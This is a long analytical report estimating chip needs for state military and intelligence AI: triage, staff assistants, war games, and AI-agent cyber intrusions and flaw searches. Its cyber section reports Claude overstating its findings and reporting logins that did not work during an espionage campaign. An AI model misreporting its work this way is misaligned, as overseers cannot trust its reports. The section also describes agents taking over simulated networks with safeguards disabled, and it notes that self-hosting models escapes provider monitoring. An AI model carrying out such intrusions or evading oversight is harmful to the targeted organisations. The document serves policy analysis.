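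Chips sit idle less if some of their work can wait. A service could answer analysts' questions during the day and use the same chips to read its backlog of documents at night. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) describes software that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to run live and background work together on Ascend chips. On the company's own data, the software completed three times as much background work as either of two simpler scheduling methods without slowing live requests beyond the agreed limit. On a public set of coding requests, it completed only 75% more than one method and 17% more than the other.

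Some chips will sit idle even when there is work for them. Zuo and colleagues simulated a mix of jobs that each needed a linked block of about ten chips. A 384-chip system could use over 94% of its chips, while a 224-chip system could use less than 91%. With slightly larger blocks, the smaller system's figure fell below 85%. The rest sat idle because the free blocks were too small for the next job. Adding 10% for spares to cover broken chips is reasonable for a large fleet, but small sites need proportionally more.

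### Why isolated networks need more chips

Intelligence and military work often has to run on closed networks, and at least one Chinese military procurement notice requires the model to run without internet access. If two networks cannot exchange data, they cannot share chips, so each needs its own serving group. For R1 at 8 bits, vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* specifies one server with eight 910Cs.

A small group is also slower per chip, because more of each chip's memory goes to weights and less to serving requests. Split evenly, R1's weights take up 42 GB of each chip's memory in a group of 16, but about 4 GB in a group of 160. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* gives an example of this memory effect on other hardware. In its 2026 tests of a 70-billion-parameter model on long inputs, a pool of 32 cheaper chips handled 92 requests at once, while a server of eight graphics processors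 handled 32.

R1's design makes small batches even less efficient. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different requests use different experts, so a large batch may use almost all of the model's parameters, about 18 times as many as a single token. A site with a handful of users will rarely have enough requests to spread out the time it takes to read those parameters.

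Huawei's decode rates, which came from groups of 160 and 144 chips, are therefore too high to assume for a small site. The prefill rate is less of a concern because it came from groups of 16.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) uses 96 Nvidia H100s to compare larger groups with a baseline of six independent groups of 16. In the larger groups, with 32 chips for prefill or 72 for decode, each chip read up to 3.3 times as many tokens and wrote 5.2 times as many. LMSYS attributes the decode gain largely to batches four times as large. But the larger groups also had better software, which explains most of the prefill gain, and an H100 has less memory than a 910C, which constrains small groups especially. For both reasons, the penalty for using small groups is probably smaller on Huawei's chips.

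A guide to running R1 on Huawei's own hardware, SGLang's *DeepSeek-R1*, supports that. It gives settings for 8, 16 and 32 chips, with inputs of about 3,500 tokens, outputs of about 1,500 and a target of 50 milliseconds per token. The number of simultaneous requests puts a ceiling on the output:

| Chips | Weights | Requests at once | Most output tokens per second per chip | Share of the formula's rate |
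| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4-bit | 224 | 560 | 52% |
| 16 | 4-bit | 416 | 520 | 48% |
| 32 | 8-bit | 1,024 | 640 | 59% |

The formula gives about 1,080 tokens per second for the same mix of input and output. Real output would be somewhat below the ceilings because requests also spend time in prefill. But the penalty falls mainly on decode, so it should be smaller for work that is mostly reading. Half the formula's rate is a reasonable working figure for a small site.

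Reaching even that depends on the software. In JD.com's tests of R1 on eight 910Cs, the Ascend version of vLLM was too slow to meet the speed target, and JD.com's own program produced about 1.4 times as much output as Huawei's.

Small sites are also more vulnerable to breakdowns, and a site with only one server has no backup if it fails. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, Huawei's cloud service first used small clusters, which wasted capacity because they could pool few requests, and a fault in prefill also stopped decode. Huawei then moved to larger shared clusters, where it could shut down some prefill groups to free chips for a broken decode group.

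### Fifty small sites or one large one

Suppose a state has 800 chips and can either put them all in one place or give 16 each to 50 isolated sites. The large site would fill just over two of Huawei's 384-chip systems, enough to form groups like those in the tests. Assume it runs at full speed and 50% utilisation, while the small sites run at half speed. If the small sites' chips are three quarters busy during an eight-hour working day and idle otherwise, their average utilisation is 25%.

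| | One site of 800 chips | 50 sites of 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed relative to Huawei's tests | 100% | 50% |
| Utilisation | 50% | 25% |
| Output tokens per chip per day | 22 million | 5.6 million |
| Total output tokens per day | 18 billion | 4.5 billion |

At eight input tokens per output token, the isolated sites do a quarter of the work. A single site could do the same amount of work with 200 chips. Half of the difference comes from the assumption about working hours, and the difference would be smaller if there were a backlog of documents to process overnight.

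A single large site also needs fewer spare chips to cover swings in demand and broken servers. If demand at the 50 sites rises and falls independently, their combined demand varies, relative to its average, about a seventh as much as demand at one site. That advantage mostly disappears in a crisis, when every site is busy at once. For breakdowns, 80 spare chips would give the large site a 10% reserve. Each small site would need a third server to keep its full capacity after losing one, or 400 extra chips across the 50 sites. If half capacity is enough in an emergency, each small site can instead run a separate copy of the model on each of its two servers. According to SGLang's settings, this does not reduce speed with 4-bit weights.

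For a light workload, the number of networks affects the chip count far more than the number of tokens does. If the agency's 10,000 people were spread over the 50 sites, their billion tokens a day would still amount to about five chips' worth of work at full speed. A single eight-chip server could handle that at one shared site. Fifty isolated sites would need at least 400 chips, or 800 with a backup server at each site, and those 800 chips would be busy less than 1% of the time.

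Fifty offices can share fewer than fifty networks, because a network cut off from the internet can still connect many offices to one data centre. The minimum number of chips therefore depends on how many networks are cut off from each other. Each additional network needs more chips if the model is larger. A model of 5 trillion parameters needs 48 chips at 8 bits, so 50 networks would need at least 2,400, however few queries they handled. Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve that to 1,200.

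## Chips for intelligence triage and planning support

Intelligence services collect far more text, speech and imagery than their analysts can review. A frontier model is useful for triage because it can read most languages, follow a description of what an analyst wants, and recognise relevant documents even if they contain none of the expected words.

### The funnel

Running a frontier model over every document would be wasteful, because much simpler programs can discard most of them. A triage system therefore filters documents in stages. Ordinary software first removes duplicates, spam and messages with no link to a person, place or topic of interest. A small language model then gives each remaining document a rough score, and the frontier model receives only those that score well. It translates them if necessary, pulls out names, dates and places, and ranks the documents for the analysts.

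The US military's best-known AI system, Maven, began as a tool for searching drone video. In 2017, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching footage for small signs of a threat, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley told Congress that Project Maven used AI models to search the footage and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, also searches large collections of intelligence reports and drafts summaries and possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China’s Military AI Wish List* (2026) found from procurement notices that the Chinese military wants similar tools, including software that collects news and social media in bulk to predict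 unrest.

### The triage estimate

Suppose the frontier model processes 100 million documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 160 of them in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take 625,000 people. The model writes 50 tokens about each document, enough for a score, a few names and a one-line reason.

The model then reads 100 billion tokens a day and writes 5 billion. At the measured speeds of R1 on a 910C, reading takes 17.7 million seconds of chip time and writing takes 2.6 million. At 50% utilisation, the job needs about 470 chips, or 520 with 10% added for spares. Huawei's projected reading speed would cut the 470 to about 400.

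The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chips, before spares |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 470 |
| 10 million documents a day | 47 |
| 1 billion documents a day | 4,700 |
| 4,000 tokens per document | 1,700 |
| 500 tokens written on each document | 1,000 |
| 1,000 tokens written on each document | 1,600 |

The last row roughly covers translating every document in full, or letting the model reason at some length before it gives a score. A service would probably do neither on the first reading, and could instead give the top 1% of documents a second, slower reading. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of related files with each of those million documents and writes 2,000 tokens of analysis, the second reading adds only about 65 chips.

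The earlier stages of the funnel save the most chips. Suppose the service collects a billion documents a day. The frontier model would need 4,700 chips to read them all. A small model with 1 billion active parameters does about one thirty-seventh as much arithmetic per token as R1, so it could read the same documents with about 110 chips. If it forwards one document in ten to the frontier model, the frontier model needs 470 chips and the whole system needs 580.

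The drawback is missed documents. If the small model wrongly rejects 5% of the documents that matter, those documents never reach the frontier model. A service that is short of chips can still do triage, but it has to set a higher threshold and will miss more. The effect would be small for a service with a few thousand chips, because its frontier model could read most of what the simple filters leave.

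The model needs instructions with each document on what to look for. If these are 500 tokens long and cached, they add about 80 chips to the estimate, based on Huawei's measurements of cached input. But triage can often wait until night, which allows higher utilisation. At 80% utilisation, the original example needs about 290 chips instead of 470.

### Speech, images and video

The estimate covers only text. The obvious way to handle speech is to have a specialised model transcribe each recording and then treat the transcript as a document. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour of conversation is about 12,000 tokens. R1 would need about 50 chips to read the transcripts of a million hours of calls a day. Transcription would take additional chips, and R1's speed is a poor guide to how many. Poor recordings and unfamiliar dialects also produce errors that the frontier model can't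 always detect from the transcript.

Chip needs for images are harder to estimate because models differ in how many tokens they use per image, and more detail takes more tokens. Suppose a model the size of R1 uses 1,000 tokens per video frame and processes one frame a second. One camera then produces 86 million tokens a day, which takes about a third of a chip to process. A thousand drone feeds would need about 350 chips, and a million street cameras would need 350,000. Processing all 30 frames in each second would take 30 times as many chips.

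Agencies therefore have a strong reason to screen footage with small image-recognition models and send the frontier model only the frames those models flag. The small models also need chips, but how many depends more on resolution and frame rate than on the factors in the text estimate. *Written Statement for the Record* describes plans to analyse drone footage on portable computing units near the front, partly so that the work can continue without a connection.

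The largest video workloads would come from domestic surveillance. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that Chinese police are building DeepSeek's models into camera systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds, although most police applications are still pilots. Using a frontier-size model to process the video from every camera in a large city would take far more chips than everything else in this section, but that would be mass surveillance rather than triage for analysts.

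### What American forces have used

The best real figures come from Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven. Stanley said in a sworn statement, reported by C4ISRNET (2026), that American forces also used xAI's Grok, so frontier models were already doing some of the work this section covers.

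American officials have given three token counts. They cover different things, so the table converts each separately, assuming eight input tokens per output token:

| Workload | Tokens per day | Chips with R1 | Chips with a model needing 3 times as many | Chips with a model needing 8 times as many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic workflows during the campaign | 894 million | 4 | 13 | 35 |
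| Maven on the top-secret network, June 2026 | Nearly 2 billion | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Maven on its busiest reported day | About 20 billion | 100 | 300 | 800 |

The first count comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, the second from Stanley's sworn statement, and the third from a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense. Several later accounts, including Suhy's *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* (2026), treat 20 billion as the daily average for the whole campaign, but the spokesperson said only that usage reached that level at one point.

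On its busiest reported day, during a campaign that struck 13,000 targets, Maven processed a fifth as many tokens as the triage example. About 100 Ascend 910Cs running R1 could have handled that load, or about 800 running a model that needs eight times as many chips. The token counts probably leave out most of the image recognition, and they don't cover the intelligence agencies' own systems. The mix of input and output tokens is also unknown, but it has little effect on the number of chips. At 25 input tokens per output token, the busiest day would have taken about 90 chips with R1 instead of 100.

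The size of the models is a bigger uncertainty, and the models are changing. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move its classified AI work to other companies' models.

Stanley nonetheless calls computing power a bottleneck, and told a conference in May that his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand. One likely reason is the size of the surge. Breaking Defense reports that peak daily usage rose by 4,425%, which implies an earlier peak of about 440 million tokens. A fleet at 50% utilisation could not absorb a 45-fold increase. Another likely reason is that the department has to provide capacity separately at each level of classification. Neither problem takes a very large number of chips to solve. A state that expected such a surge could keep several hundred chips in reserve,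 or take them from less urgent work.

The Pentagon is planning for much more computing capacity. Stanley's testimony describes national computing centres of over 100 megawatts, regional centres of over 10 megawatts, and portable units of up to 1 megawatt. If a chip and its share of the networking and cooling draw about 1.5 kilowatts, a 1-megawatt unit could power about 670 chips, more than the triage example needs to run R1. The national centres could each power more than 65,000 chips, but their stated purpose is to train models.

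### Staff assistants

Part of the load from planning support comes from everyday help for military staff, who might ask a model to draft an order, compare two supply routes or check a plan against intelligence reports. With AI agents, a single request can set off dozens of steps.

This estimate assumes 100,000 heavy users, which is about the number of people who use Maven. Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The best-documented example of heavy use per person is Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. That is about 24 million tokens per person per day. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, Epoch AI estimates about 1 million output tokens per person per day.

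At that rate, the model would read 2.5 trillion tokens and write 100 billion a day for the 100,000 users. Reading takes 442 million seconds of chip time and writing takes 51 million, so the service needs about 11,400 chips. The assumed ratio of input to output tokens has little effect on this number. If Meta's total is spread over 100,000 military users without rounding, the service needs about 10,300 chips at a ratio of 25 to 1 and 11,700 at 8 to 1.

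Caching and long inputs change the estimate more. If 80% of the input is already in the cache, as Epoch AI assumes for coding agents, the number of chips falls to about 6,300. But if the 910C slows down on long inputs as Nvidia's chips do, the number before caching rises to about 15,000. About 10,000 chips is a reasonable estimate for R1, which means about 30,000 for a typical frontier model of 2026.

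It is much less certain that military staff would use AI as intensively as Meta's employees. Many of those employees write software, and coding agents use tokens unusually fast. Maven's users averaged at most about 400,000 tokens each on its busiest day, if the May figure of 50,000 users is roughly right for that day. Meta's average was about sixty times as high.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, shows how quickly the number of users can grow. It opened in December 2025 and offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Officials reported 1.2 million users in May 2026 and 1.7 million in September, out of about 3 million personnel, and Harper reports that about half a million of them use AI almost every day. Other reports are hard to reconcile with these figures. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June total as daily users, and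 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than Harper's count of everyone who had ever used the platform. The half million is the most useful figure here because it refers to regular users.

The number of chips needed to serve those half million people depends almost entirely on how many tokens each person uses. The Army has given staff on another platform, Ask Sage, at least 200,000 tokens a month each, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*. If all half million used exactly that much, serving them with R1 would take only 17 chips, compared with about 57,000 at Meta's rate.

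The Army's experience suggests that 200,000 tokens a month is too little. It announced unlimited tokens in May and had used up its pool by mid-June. But WIRED describes the pool as an annual package of 100 million tokens, which would have covered the standard allowance for only about 42 people. One 910C could have processed all of it in about half a day, so the fact that the Army ran out of tokens it had paid for is weak evidence of a chip shortage.

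Military use could still approach Meta's level fairly soon. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. If use per person on Maven grew at that rate, it would close a sixtyfold gap in less than two years. Use per person will probably grow more slowly, since some of the tenfold growth comes from new users, but a planner in 2026 could not safely assume that staff will keep using as little as they do now.

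### Repeated war games

The other load comes from running the same war game many times. In a war game, players act as commanders on each side and respond to one another's moves. AI agents can play thousands of games, instead of the few that people can manage, with different weather, forces or opening moves. A planning staff can then look for options that work in most of them.

Suppose each game has 20 AI players and lasts 100 turns, and each player processes 20,000 tokens per turn. One game then takes 40 million tokens, and 10,000 games take 400 billion. At 25 input tokens per output token, that requires 76 million seconds of chip time. Finishing in a week at 50% utilisation takes about 250 chips. Because each player processes the game's history again every turn, caching could cut the number to about 125 chips.

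The deadline matters as much as the number of games. A staff that wants the results in one day needs seven times as many chips, or about 1,750. Extra chips can't shorten the run below a certain time, because each turn has to wait for the one before. At 50 milliseconds per token, a single game takes more than an hour even if all 20 players write at the same time. A faster setting could cut that to about 20 minutes, but would use more chip time per token.

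Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken a conventional team of planners 48 hours. Reuters, which found the claim in a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, could not verify it.

The claim is plausible only if each assessment was very simple. Planners who get through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours spend about 17 seconds on each. Playing 10,000 games of 40 million tokens each in 48 seconds would have required about 1.6 million 910Cs, even ignoring the time each game takes to play out. If the model only read a 1,000-token description of each scenario and wrote 50 tokens about it, about 40 fully used chips would have been enough. The researchers may also have used a conventional simulation for most of the work and the language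 model only to set up scenarios or interpret the results. In any of these cases, the number of scenarios is weak evidence of the quality of the planning.

The same review describes other Chinese work on planning and targeting. Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles, says its technology runs on Huawei chips and can quickly identify targets in satellite images. Military-linked academics still mention American hardware more often in their patent applications. Reuters found 35 that mention Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. A patent application doesn't show that anyone has built the system, let alone that the armed forces use it.

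The United States also has a simulation programme, Ender's Foundry, which Stanley's testimony describes as an environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises. The testimony gives no figures for the programme's computing power. Much military simulation relies on physics and fixed rules rather than language models, so a programme like this may use many chips and few tokens, or the reverse.

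Running more war games also doesn't correct a model's bad judgement. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese military researchers have found that one of DeepSeek's smaller models sometimes produces dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. If every player in a game has the same tendency, 10,000 games will mostly repeat the same mistake. A planning staff might learn more from a few hundred games that people review carefully, and those would need only a handful of chips.

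### Whether staff use is still a narrow use

Staff assistants take far more chips than either triage or war games, unless the service uses the frontier model on huge amounts of video. The table adds a smaller group of 5,000 specialist planners, who use AI as heavily as the 100,000 staff:

| Use | Chips with R1 | Typical frontier model of 2026 | Cautious upper figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage of 100 million documents a day | 470 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
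| 10,000 war games a week | 250 | 750 | 2,000 |
| Assistants for 5,000 planners | 570 | 1,700 | 4,600 |
| Assistants for 100,000 staff | 11,400 | 34,000 | 91,000 |

Much of what the 100,000 staff would do is ordinary office work. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil partly for back-office tasks, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials use AI to write the reports Congress requires, which rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. The Jamestown Foundation says police in China mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks. AI may save a great deal of time on this work, but an army that had to do it more slowly could still plan and fight. In terms of computing power, this work looks like a small part of economy-wide AI use, even though it takes place inside a ministry.

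Broad access to AI assistants arguably still counts as a military capability. Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese military sees AI decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses it perceives in its officers. If that is the aim, giving good assistants only to a few elite planners would leave out the weaker officers, who need them most. Logistics and maintenance can also determine how long a force can keep fighting, even though they look like paperwork.

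However, much of the staff work doesn't need a frontier model. Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon has to match the size of its models to the task to reduce the cost of inference. Suhy, chief technology officer of a technology company, similarly proposes that software send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it and that the Pentagon protect a reserve for emergencies. If four fifths of the tokens went to a model with a tenth of R1's active parameters, the 100,000 staff would need about 3,200 chips instead of 11,400.

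A state that built the full staff fleet would need few, if any, extra chips for triage and war games. At 50% utilisation, the fleet's 11,400 chips have idle capacity equal to 5,700 chips running around the clock. Triage and war games together need only about 360 of those, and most of that work can wait until the staff have gone home. Sharing the chips would mean putting all three uses on one network, which security rules might not allow.

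An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications." Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell chips to China. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on which applications count. If only triage and planning support count, a state with 1,000 910C-class chips could run R1 for the triage and the weekly war games and still serve about 2,400 planners who use it as heavily as Meta's employees use AI.

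## Chips for cyber operations

The number of chips needed for cyber operations depends on how many AI agents a service runs and for how long, whereas for triage it depends on the number of documents and for staff assistants on the number of users. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program, and works on it for hours, running tools, reading the results and choosing what to try next. One person can start a hundred agents about as easily as one, so demand for chips can keep growing until the service runs out of targets or of people to supervise the work.

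Agents also process far more tokens than they write, because the software resends their whole history at every step. An agent that takes 1,000 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens processes 100 million tokens but may write only one or two million. If the history gets too long, the software replaces the oldest part with a summary.

Searching software for flaws and breaking into networks need separate chip estimates. A service can search for flaws on its own machines without its targets noticing, but an intrusion takes place on someone else's network, where the attacker first needs a way in and defenders may be watching.

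### The cost of one attempt

The best public token counts come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full 32-step attack, and it lets a model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

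With eight input tokens per output token, R1 on a 910C needs about 21,400 seconds of chip time to process 100 million tokens. At 50% utilisation, that takes one chip about half a day, or half a chip-day. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work.

| Budget | Tokens | Chip-days with R1 | Model needing 3 times as many | Model needing 8 times as many |
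| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's standard limit for short tasks | 2.5 million | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Smallest budget that completed The Last Ones | 30 million | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Full attempt at a range | 100 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| A week of human work | 1 billion or more | 5 or more | 15 or more | 40 or more |

R1 itself would probably fail most of these tasks.

The table leaves out caching, which saves agents a lot of chip time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At $85, the average token costs a small fraction of Anthropic's list price for new input, so most of the tokens must have come from the cache. With 25 input tokens per output token and 90% of the input cached,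 Huawei's measurements imply about a quarter of a chip-day per attempt. DeepSeek's price suggests even less, since $1.19 would rent a high-end chip for perhaps an hour, though the company may be selling below cost. But long histories slow a chip down, so half a chip-day is a reasonable planning figure.

As with war games, extra chips can speed up a single attempt only so far. At the speeds Huawei tested, an agent takes four to 14 hours to write a million tokens, plus the time it spends waiting for its tools.

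Recent models complete much harder tests in a similar time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

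The $50 gives a rough estimate of the chips needed. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $15 million, or $50 per million. If GPT-6.2 Astra costs about the same, the attempt produced at most a million output tokens. Even if the model read a hundred new tokens for each one it wrote, R1 would have needed only about five hours on a single 910C to process that much text. A model that needs eight times as many chips would have needed eight 910Cs for the same five hours.

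### Searching software for flaws

The clearest published costs for a flaw search come from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

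Anthropic gave these costs in dollars, so the number of tokens depends on the price. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At eight input tokens per output token and without caching, $20,000 buys about 550 million tokens, which R1 could process in under three chip-days. Caching would lower the average price, so the same money would buy more tokens. At the 85 cents per million that AISI's figures imply for Opus, it would buy 23.5 billion tokens, which would take R1 about 120 chip-days. This estimate is probably too high, because Mythos costs several times as much per token as Opus.

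The range of 3 to 120 chip-days is wide, but a state could supply even the upper figure. If the model needs eight times as many chips as R1, the whole OpenBSD search takes between 22 and 930 chip-days. A service with 1,000 chips could finish it in about a day or less if it ran enough of the agents in parallel.

A service would need 8 to 320 chips to search 1,000 programs a year this thoroughly with R1, and 60 to 2,600 with the larger model. It could need fewer chips by searching only the software its targets use. It could also run a broader, shallower search. Carlini and colleagues tried one run on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. If those runs were as long as the ones on OpenBSD, the whole sweep would have taken about 20 to 820 chip-days with R1.

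Human review slows this work down, but mainly for defenders. Anthropic paid professionals to check each report before sending it to the people who maintain the software. By April 2026, the model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws, but the professionals had reviewed only 198 reports, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. An attacker doesn't need to report flaws and could pick the few that fit its targets. For the memory errors Anthropic concentrated on, a standard program can also confirm automatically that a flaw is real.

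### Running many intrusions at once

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-documented campaign, in which a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

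Anthropic didn't publish the number of tokens, but it reported several operations per second at the peak. Suppose that means five requests per second, each with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. R1 would need about 25 chips running at full capacity, or about 12 if 90% of the input were cached. A model that needs eight times as many chips would take about 200 without caching. The average load over the campaign was presumably much lower.

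The group got caught because it relied on the service of an American company, Anthropic, which noticed the activity, banned accounts over the following ten days and warned the victims. A state that ran its own copy of a model on its own chips would have no provider watching. It might want a few hundred domestic chips for this reason alone, even if a foreign model were better and cheaper to rent.

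The number of intrusions one person can supervise is harder to estimate. In one example from the campaign, the AI worked for one to four hours and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. At those rates, an operator who did nothing else could supervise about 20 to 30 intrusions. But Anthropic also estimated that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, which would mean one operator could supervise only four to nine. The lower figures seem more realistic, since operators also had to choose targets and set up the work.

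They also had to check the AI's output. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported obtaining logins that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models may be more reliable, but a service that wants to avoid detection would probably still have people approve the riskiest steps.

### An upper example with 10,000 agents

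An upper example comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) described how a group of about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, finding the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Cyber agents would use different tools, but they would also work in parallel for days, run code and share what they found.

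Suppose 10,000 agents each write an average of 35 tokens per second and read eight tokens for each one they write. At Huawei's measured speeds, running them on R1 would take about 675 fully used 910Cs. Huawei's projected reading speed would cut that to 600. These figures are slightly too low because they assume a setting at which each agent gets only about 20 tokens per second. The faster setting of 30 milliseconds per token would take about 850 chips.

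The rate of 35 tokens per second is an assumption, but it seems about right given OpenAI's totals. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem. If 10,000 agents shared that work evenly over 88 hours, each produced 41 tokens per second, which would take about 1,000 chips. The true rate per agent could be quite different, since OpenAI gave only the approximate number of agents and moved some from other problems during the work.

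Cyber agents may write more slowly, because they often wait for a program to run or a network to respond. If waiting halved their average rate, the 10,000 agents would need about 430 chips. Longer histories would increase the number of chips needed. With 25 input tokens per output token, the agents would need about 1,900 chips without caching, or about 1,000 with 90% of the input cached.

At Willison's price, the mathematics project's 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million, not counting input. OpenAI executives told reporters that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. At the same rate per agent, that took about a hundredth as much computing power at any moment, or about ten 910Cs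 running R1.

For intrusions, the number of agents per target matters too. Lohn described the attacker in the 2025 campaign as combining about twenty AI models, each with its own purpose. If every intrusion uses 20 agents, 10,000 agents can work on 500 networks at once. Supervising them would take 17 to 125 operators on duty at any time, depending on which of Anthropic's figures is closer, and about four times as many staff to cover nights and weekends. A large intelligence service could probably find those people, though skilled ones are scarce.

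| Work | Chips with R1 | Typical frontier model of 2026 | Cautious upper figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching 1,000 programs a year | 8–320 | 23–960 | 60–2,600 |
| 100 intrusions at once (2,000 agents) | 170 | 510 | 1,400 |
| 500 intrusions at once (10,000 agents) | 850 | 2,600 | 6,800 |

The intrusion figures assume that chips are always busy. That's realistic for a campaign that runs day and night, but a fleet that averages 50% utilisation would need twice as many chips. All three rows leave out spares.

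A small isolated unit could start with a single eight-chip server. Running R1, the server has enough memory for about 77 agents with histories of 100,000 tokens each, which is almost enough for four intrusions with 20 agents each.

### What more chips buy

With more chips, the service can give each attempt a larger token budget or make more attempts. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that frontier models complete 80% of the time from about two hours of human work to about 14. Models gained most where they could check their own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeded. On a 910C running R1, the 50-million-token budget takes about three hours of chip time, compared with nine minutes for the smaller one.

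Extra tokens help less as the token budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and attempts with a limit of 50 million cost around $10 on average. At some point the cost of each success also starts to rise, because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or have no way forward, and it's better to start again or move to another target.

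Better weights can matter more than any number of chips. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten and completed a second range that no model had solved before. If each attempt used its full 100 million tokens and the model needed eight times as many chips as R1, each success on The Last Ones would have taken 13 chip-days with the first version and under seven with the newer one. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

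Carlini and colleagues saw an even larger difference when they asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. A service with the older model would have needed about ninety times as many attempts to match that number, assuming the model could keep finding new attacks.

A state can partly make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the American AI safety institute MIRI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute for inference. At that ratio, 100 intrusions would require more than 4,000 chips instead of 170. Running a model for longer helps only up to a point, because performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every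 period MIRI examined. That number has grown over time, so a fleet that is large enough for today's models may be too small for next year's.

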